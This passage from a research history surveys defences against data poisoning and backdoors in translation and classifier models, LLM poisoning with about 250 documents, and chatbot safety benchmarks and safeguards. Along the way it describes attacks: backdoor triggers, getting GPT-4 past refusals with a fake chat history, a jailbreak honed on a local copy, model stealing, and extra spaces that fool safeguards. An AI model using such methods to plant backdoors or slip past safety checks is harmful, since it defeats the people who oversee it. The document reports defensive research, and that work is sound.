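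| Questions | 95.1 | 80.2 | 30.8 | 87.4 |

Training took about 2.2 times as long. A defender also has to choose c and σ without seeing the attack success rate, whereas the best results came from settings the researchers could compare afterwards.

In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Jagielski and Oprea argue that robust learning explains much of differential privacy's success against poisoning, and that differential privacy is not itself the defence. The convolutional network's result fits this view, because it came from shortening the gradients without adding noise, a method that gives no privacy guarantee.

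### Cleaning translation data

For translation, the group removed suspicious sentence pairs before training. Wang, He and colleagues (2022) presented a method for this, DOA (Detect Outlier Alignment), in *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*. It relies on two common signs of poisoning: the translation contains something the original does not, and it reads less naturally as a result. DOA needs the training text, a program that matches words with their translations, and a good language model for the target language (they used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model).

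DOA works through the following steps:

1. It matches the words in each sentence pair and lists the short phrases that appear as translations of one another.
2. For each phrase pair that occurs often enough, it takes a sample of the sentences that contain it.
3. It deletes one word of the translated phrase, deletes the whole phrase, or substitutes the most common other translation.
4. The language model scores each sentence before and after the change. If the change makes enough of the sentences more fluent, DOA removes every sentence pair that contains the phrase pair.

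Wang and colleagues tested German-English and Czech-English systems trained on transcripts of talks. The table gives average attack success for five of the eight kinds of attack.

| What the attack did | German: before (%) | German: after (%) | Czech: before (%) | Czech: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a word | 89.1 | 20.0 | 89.3 | 23.3 |
| Added a phrase | 83.0 | 41.3 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| Replaced a word | 57.9 | 40.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
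| Added a phrase after a nonsense trigger | 89.0 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 36.8 |
| Added a word through single-language text | 63.8 | 10.7 | 63.8 | 32.3 |

Results varied widely around the averages. In the German tests with an added phrase, DOA missed the attacks on the words for "vaccine" and "immigrant" but reduced attack success to around zero in the others. Replaced words were hard to find because the new sentence could be as fluent as the old one. In German, DOA found only 11.5% of the pairs poisoned this way, and about 95% of the pairs it removed were clean. But it removed so few pairs that BLEU changed by no more than 0.3 points in any test.

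The method is slow because the language model must score many sentences. It would also be hard to use for Javanese and other languages without strong language models, which are the languages the 2024 attack exploited.

### Translation errors without an attacker

Wang also tested how accurately unpoisoned systems translate numbers, since a wrong figure can cause financial loss or medical misinformation. *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2021), which he wrote with Xu, Cohn and others, found that leading commercial and research systems failed many of the tests, in languages with both large and small amounts of training data.

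In *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn studied sentences whose correct grammar depends on a named person's gender. Leading systems often got the grammar wrong, especially for women's names. A name could also change whether a system translated an ambiguous word favourably or unfavourably. Randomly swapping names in the training data largely removed the problem without lowering translation quality. The department lists Wang's thesis topic as adversarial machine learning for machine translation.

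### Removing triggers from the input

Many organisations download a finished model and never see its training data. *IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence designed for them. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, but not to training data or a second model.

IMBERT first lets the model predict a label and treats that prediction as correct. It then calculates how strongly the loss L depends on each word x_i:

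$$s_i = \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right\|_2$$

The words with the highest scores matter most to the prediction. In a poisoned text these are often the trigger, so IMBERT deletes the top three and runs the model again. Doing this to a clean text may remove words that carry its meaning, such as "tedious" in a film review. On film reviews with nonsense-word triggers, this simple version reduced attack success from 100% to 36.7% but lowered accuracy by 16.6 points.

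He and colleagues noticed that a poisoned model is extremely confident when it sees a trigger. Its loss is then close to zero, and all the word scores in the sentence are small. They therefore deleted a high-ranking word only if its score was below 1. This reduced the drop in accuracy to 1.0 point, but attacks succeeded 60.4% of the time.

They tested IMBERT on film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles after poisoning 20% of the training texts. It worked much better when the trigger was an inserted sentence than when it was nonsense words. With inserted sentences, attack success fell from 100% to 18.9% on film reviews and from 99.7% to 2.6% on news, while accuracy fell by 0.1 and 0.3 points. With nonsense words, attack success on news fell only to 43.9%. When the researchers gave IMBERT the number of trigger words in each film review, attack success fell to 12.2%, so much of the remaining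 weakness came from always deleting up to three words.

IMBERT hardly worked when the trigger was a sentence structure, because there was no particular word to delete. On film reviews, the attack's success rate fell only from 95.5% to 94.1%. Xuanli He and colleagues partly blamed the attack itself, because the program that rewrote sentences to add the trigger often damaged their meaning.

They also found that further training on clean reviews left the nonsense-word backdoor in BERT fully effective. Training on clean data had almost erased the planted translations in 2021, but because it does not work against every attack, it cannot replace other defences.

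### Words that predict a label too well

Defenders who do have the training data can look for the trigger there. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023), by He, Qiongkai Xu (then at Melbourne) and colleagues, treats a backdoor as an extreme case of the familiar problem of a model relying on a word that happens to occur with a label. Their filter needs only the texts and labels, with no trained model or clean data for comparison.

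For each word a and label y, the filter compares how often the label occurs with that word, p̂, with how often it occurs overall, p. If n texts contain the word, the score is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so that p is 0.5. A word that occurs in 100 reviews, all of them negative, has a score of (1 − 0.5)/0.05 = 10 for the negative label. A word that occurs in 55 negative and 45 positive reviews scores (0.55 − 0.5)/0.05 = 1, which could easily be chance.

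The filter calculates this score for every word and marks those more than 18 standard deviations from the average score. It then removes every text that contains a marked word and has the suspicious label. A second version does the same with grammatical patterns, which it obtains by parsing each sentence into a tree. By default, the researchers applied the grammar filter before the word filter.

They tested four datasets, again poisoning 20% of the training texts: film reviews, offensive tweets, news articles, and questions paired with possible answers. On film reviews, the filter cut attack success from 100% to 9.0% for nonsense words and to 3.4% for an inserted sentence. A model trained on clean data makes the same mistakes on 9.0% and 2.9% of those texts, so neither attack still had much effect. Average accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. The filter also discarded many clean texts,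 keeping between 56% and 81% of the training data.

Triggers that are not single words are harder to catch because they spread the evidence over many words, most of which also occur in clean text. Suppose "when" occurs in 1,000 clean reviews, half of them negative, and an attack adds 100 negative reviews with an unusual structure that uses "when". The word now occurs in 1,100 reviews, 600 of them negative, which gives it a score of about 3, compared with 10 for a nonsense word that occurs only in the 100 poisoned reviews. An attack that uses many different synonyms spreads the evidence even further. The grammar filter helps catch triggers based on sentence structure, but clean sentences share many of the same patterns.

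When the trigger was a sentence structure, the filter cut the attack's success rate on film reviews from 95.9% to 29.7%, compared with 16.9% for a clean model. On news, the filter found about 93% of the poisoned articles, but the success rate remained at 99.5% because the roughly 1,550 articles it missed were enough to plant the backdoor.

### From a few suspicious texts to the rest

*SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the most obvious poisoned texts and looks for the rest by their similarity to these. It needs the training data and a model trained on it, but not clean data or a description of the trigger.

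The defender first trains a model on the suspicious data and records, after each of E passes through the data, the probability p_e that it gives to each text's label. Because models learn triggers easily, they tend to become overconfident on poisoned texts. SEEP measures this with

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \frac{1}{1 - p_e}$$

The fraction magnifies small differences near certainty, turning probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 into 100 and 1,000. SEEP takes the 1% of texts with the highest values as its starting set. It then adds the five nearest neighbours of each text, using the model's representations, and repeats the search. It stops when the new texts are no longer close enough to the starting set, based on a statistical estimate of density. The defender removes all the texts found and trains a new model.

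The table shows attack success on two of the four datasets, with 20% of the training texts poisoned. It includes a test of the word filter against a synonym attack, which the 2023 paper did not cover. The last column gives the rate at which a model trained on clean data makes the same mistakes.

| Data and trigger | No defence (%) | Word filter (%) | SEEP (%) | Clean model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
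| Film reviews: nonsense words | 100.0 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Film reviews: inserted sentence | 100.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Film reviews: sentence structure | 95.9 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Film reviews: synonyms | 97.7 | 96.6 | 29.4 | 22.4 |
| News: nonsense words | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| News: inserted sentence | 99.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| News: sentence structure | 99.8 | 99.6 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| News: synonyms | 99.2 | 98.9 | 20.1 | 1.3 |

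SEEP lowered average accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any dataset. It discarded 13.4% of the clean news articles, but only 0.4% of the clean question-and-answer pairs. It was weakest on offensive tweets, where it reduced the average attack success rate from 98.5% to 50.4%. The average rate on those tweets was already about 43% for a clean model, but the synonym attack still succeeded in 76.9% of cases, compared with 49.6% for a clean model.

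SEEP needed both stages. When He and colleagues removed the same number of film reviews by confidence alone, the synonym attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time. When they used the plain average probability to choose the starting set for the question-and-answer data, the search then discarded 88% of the clean texts. SEEP also worked with less poison. When 1% of the film reviews were poisoned, it cut the synonym attack's success rate from 83.9% to 26.3%.

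### Large generative models

These classifier experiments mostly used far more poisoned data than an attacker would need against a large generative model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). About 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much clean training data as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned later training on specific tasks.

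Xu and colleagues had seen part of this in 2021. When they kept equal numbers of poisoned and correct examples of a phrase, attacks succeeded more often as both numbers grew, so the ratio alone did not determine the result. But when the large translation system had 6,356 correct examples of the phrase under attack, 1,024 poisoned pairs achieved only a 16% success rate. The trigger in the 2025 experiments had almost no ordinary uses, so few correct examples competed with the poisoned ones. Together, the results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the whole dataset, but that correct examples of the same phrase can raise the number an attacker needs.

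This is a problem for SEEP in its current form. In a collection of one million documents with 250 poisoned ones, its starting set would contain 10,000 documents, of which at least 97.5% would be clean. The search would then mostly find more clean documents. A defender could choose a smaller starting set, but would have to guess how many documents were poisoned.

The word filter could in principle detect a small number of poisoned examples, since 250 uses of a word with the same rare label would produce a very high score. However, free-form text has no fixed labels to count, so the defender would first have to decide which kinds of output to look for. IMBERT has a similar problem because it starts from one predicted label. It also needs internal calculations that users of closed models cannot see. Limiting each example's influence doesn't depend on labels and could apply more directly to free-form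 text, but the extra training time would be expensive for a large model.

He and colleagues tested SEEP with two larger language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. On film reviews, it reduced the synonym attack's success rate from about 98% to 18.3% and 16.8%. This shows that SEEP can handle larger models, but He and colleagues used both models as classifiers, so the test doesn't show that it can protect free-form answers. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in models trained to follow instructions can spread from one or two poisoned languages to many others, and that the attack still worked against the defences they tried.

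## Where the researchers went, and what they work on now

By 2023, the Melbourne group had begun to disperse. Baldwin joined the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi in 2022 and became its provost in 2024, while keeping his professorship at Melbourne. Han joined him at MBZUAI after finishing his doctorate in 2023. Others moved to technology companies or other universities. Cohn stayed at Melbourne but has also published under a Google affiliation.

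### Han and LibrAI

In September 2025, Han described himself as the co-founder and chief executive of LibrAI, a company that tests AI systems for safety, and a researcher at MBZUAI. The university's start-up centre had supported the company since its founding in 2023. Two of its first members, Haonan Li and Yuxia Wang, had been Baldwin's doctoral students at Melbourne. (They are different people from Yitong Li and Jun Wang.)

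In an interview for MBZUAI's *AI Startup Spotlight Series* (2024), Han traced his interest in AI safety to an Amazon hiring tool that discriminated against women and to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, which was biased against certain groups.

Han has worked mostly on chatbots since his doctorate. He was one of three joint lead authors of *Do-Not-Answer* (Yuxia Wang, Haonan Li and colleagues, 2023), which collects 939 questions that a responsible chatbot should refuse, correct or answer only with care. The questions cover five areas of risk: leaks of sensitive information, malicious use, discrimination and toxic language, misinformation, and unhealthy reliance on a chatbot.

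The researchers used GPT-4 to write the questions. It usually refused, so they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already started helping. Some of the questions were templates with a blank for a group, such as one asking why a certain ethnic group is lazy. They filled the blanks with races, religions, genders, personal names and organisations, including several of the protected attributes from the fairness project.

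Three annotators then judged the answers of six chatbots. LLaMA-2 gave 3 harmful answers, ChatGPT 14, Claude 16, GPT-4 23, Vicuna 52 and ChatGLM2 85. Newer models have since replaced all six. Yuxia Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a chatbot would have ranked first by refusing every request. A Chinese version by Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) added examples to test for needless refusals as well as missed risks.

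To avoid paying people to read every answer, the researchers trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels. It correctly sorted 98.1% of answers into harmful and harmless, close to GPT-4's 98.4%. But only 193 of the 5,634 answers were harmful, so a program that called everything harmless would have scored 96.6%. The classifier scored 80.4% and GPT-4 87.1% on F1 averaged over the two classes, which gives the rare harmful answers as much weight as the harmless ones. Han's fairness papers had similarly measured recall separately for each group, because overall accuracy can hide poor results on a small part of the data.

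### Scoring safety and capability together

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Haonan Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 language models from 14 organisations. It measured safety with 57 datasets, including some that test whether a model refuses harmless requests. One of the 11 risk areas was bias and discrimination.

The ranking combines a safety score x and a capability score y, both between 0 and 1:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2+(1-y)^2}{2}}$$

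Han had used the same measure, distance from an ideal model, to compare debiasing methods. This version replaces fairness and accuracy with safety and capability. The only other change is the scale, on which a perfect model now scores 1.

A model that scores 0.9 for capability and 0.5 for safety has the same simple average, 0.7, as a model that scores 0.7 for both. The Libra formula gives the first model 0.64 and the second 0.70, because it squares the shortfalls, so one large shortfall lowers the score more than two moderate ones.

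Haonan Li said in MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025) that the overall score "penalizes discrepancies between capability and safety scores". It does so only when the average of the two scores stays the same. If the second model's capability rose to 0.9 and its safety stayed at 0.7, the gap would widen but its overall score would rise to 0.78. A developer can therefore move up the ranking by improving capability alone, though raising both scores to 0.8 would give a slightly higher overall score of 0.80. Like Han's earlier measure, the formula gives both scores equal weight.

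Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked first but did poorly on a test of whether users could extract its hidden instructions. Models generally handled openly dangerous requests better than disguised ones. Models from the same company tended to fail the same tests, which Haonan Li and colleagues took as a sign that safety may depend more on training data than on factors such as size. About a third of the tests had average scores above 0.9, so they did little to distinguish the models. Many tests used GPT-4 or Claude to grade the answers, although the ranking included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make them.

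### Unequal answers and leaked secrets

The closest successor to the Melbourne fairness project is PromptDial, a collection of 2,289 English prompts written by real users. Diandaru, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026), including Han and Baldwin, labelled the prompts with the writers' sex, race, education, age, language, employment sector and nationality. They then used the prompts to test generative models on 39 datasets for tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering.

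Performance differed by up to 7.7% between demographic groups, and the differences were statistically significant in more than half of the datasets. The tone and language of the prompts may explain part of this. Li raised a similar concern about classifiers in 2018, but in PromptDial the group's language appears in the instruction to the model, so two people can ask for the same thing and get answers of different quality.

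Han also returned to privacy. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contain a user's private information even when the instructions forbid it. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), again including Han and Baldwin, trained models to follow instructions in both the reasoning and the final answer, using a separate small set of added parameters for each. Across six models, scores on privacy tests rose by as much as 51.9 percentage points, but the models sometimes became worse at their tasks. Li's 2018 method had avoided such a loss, but on the much easier problem of protecting privacy in a classifier, which doesn't need to write anything.

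Han has also worked on attacks. With Mu, He and colleagues (2025), he helped develop a way to find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training without sending the chatbot many suspicious requests. The attacker trains a local copy on the chatbot's harmless answers and practises the attack on that copy. The best attack succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

### The other researchers

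Xuanli He's professional page lists him as a research fellow at University College London, but its newest papers date from 2022. Apart from his work with Cohn, he studied how someone can steal a language model that a company offers only as a paid service, by sending it many texts and training a copy on its answers. He and Qiongkai Xu published such attacks and also developed watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output that can help the owner recognise a copy. Like a backdoor, such a watermark enters the new model through its training data, but it benefits the original model's owner.

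Qiongkai Xu supervises doctoral research at Macquarie University in Sydney. He was also an honorary fellow at Melbourne in July 2026, according to the University of Melbourne's *Mr Qiongkai Xu*. His 2025 papers include a method that removes backdoors by replacing parts of a model, and an attack that reconstructs a text from its numerical representation. That attack goes further than those in Li's 2018 experiments, which tried to infer only the author's traits. Another paper is about rewriting text to hide such traits.

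Yitong Li was a visiting scholar at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab in Shenzhen from November 2020 to November 2022. He worked mainly on conversational systems, and in 2022 he co-wrote a paper on detecting social bias in them. The Huawei post is the last one in his published record.

An undated entry on The Org lists Shen as an applied scientist at Amazon in Melbourne since June 2022. Wang interned at Meta's AI research laboratory in California in about 2022, while he was a doctoral student. He continued to publish with Cohn until at least 2024, but the internship is his last documented post outside Melbourne.

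### Cohn's work on Southeast Asian safeguards

Cohn was still a professor at Melbourne in December 2026, according to the university's page *Prof Trevor Cohn*. Two papers he co-wrote with researchers at AI Singapore, a national research programme, list his affiliation as Google but give no job title. Both papers are about safeguards, which are models that flag harmful text in users' messages to a chatbot and in its answers.

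Most safeguards learn from English examples or machine translations of them. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested whether they also work for the languages and customs of seven Southeast Asian countries. The benchmark has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, in three parts:

- The general part contains ordinary safety questions from English collections, which annotators corrected after machine translation.
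- For the second part, native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about 1,338 local topics.
- The third part starts from things people should not do in each country. Its prompts ask a chatbot to encourage such acts, explain how to do them or present them as proper behaviour.

Four annotators labelled each item in the third part. When they reached no clear majority, the researchers called the item "sensitive". Criticism of Thailand's royal family, for example, seemed safe to some annotators and unsafe to others.

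The researchers scored 20 models by the area under a precision-recall curve, with 100 as a perfect score. The curve plots precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged) as the model flags more texts.

Scores for prompts were five to six points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Local names and festivals caused little trouble when the intention was clear. But even in English, scores for prompts were about 36 points lower on the third part than on the general part, so translation alone cannot close the gap.

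The labels may exaggerate that drop. Random guessing scores close to the percentage of harmful texts, so a set with fewer harmful texts gives lower scores. Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe, which left fewer harmful prompts in the third part. They counted sensitive responses as harmful, and the drop for responses was about 21 points.

Telling a model to consider local norms helped only if it had already learned something about them. The instruction raised the score of a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text by 7.3 points on local-language prompts in the third part, but lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points.

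In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) therefore trained new safeguards on local material. Language models wrote prompts and responses on 53 cultural categories, each time taking the role of a person of a certain age, sex and country. Another model rated each text ten times on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The researchers averaged the ratings and labelled the text safe if the average was below 0.33, harmful if it was above 0.66, and sensitive if it was in between.

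They then removed examples that a simple program could label with confidence from the words alone, which left about 870,000 per language. In artificial data, harmful examples are often commands and safe ones questions, so a safeguard might learn the phrasing instead of the meaning. The word filter against backdoors by He was designed to catch the same kind of shortcut. Native speakers checked a sample and found the safety label correct in about 92% of cases. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese.

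The table compares the largest SEA-Guard model with three existing safeguards. The first three columns come from the two cultural parts of SEA-SafeguardBench, and the last two from general safety tests.

| Safeguard | Cultural prompts | Third part only, local-language prompts | Cultural responses | General prompts | General responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 73.1 | 44.1 | 66.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
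| ShieldGemma 27B | 78.0 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 90.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 74.6 | 47.6 | 72.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 80.0 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 96.3 | 92.5 |

SEA-Guard had the best cultural scores, but it led the strongest rival in each column by only about two points. Its advantage was in doing well on both prompts and responses, whereas ShieldGemma was much weaker on responses. The same researchers built the benchmark and the safeguard, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. In early trials, adding general safety data to the training set made the model worse on cultural material, so a developer who wants one safeguard for every region may have to compromise.

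Tasawong and colleagues also inserted extra spaces into harmful texts, a small change of the kind Li had studied in 2016. The safeguards they tested rated the altered texts as less harmful, although the meaning had not changed. SEA-Guard's ratings fell less than those of the other safeguards, and its largest version was the most stable.
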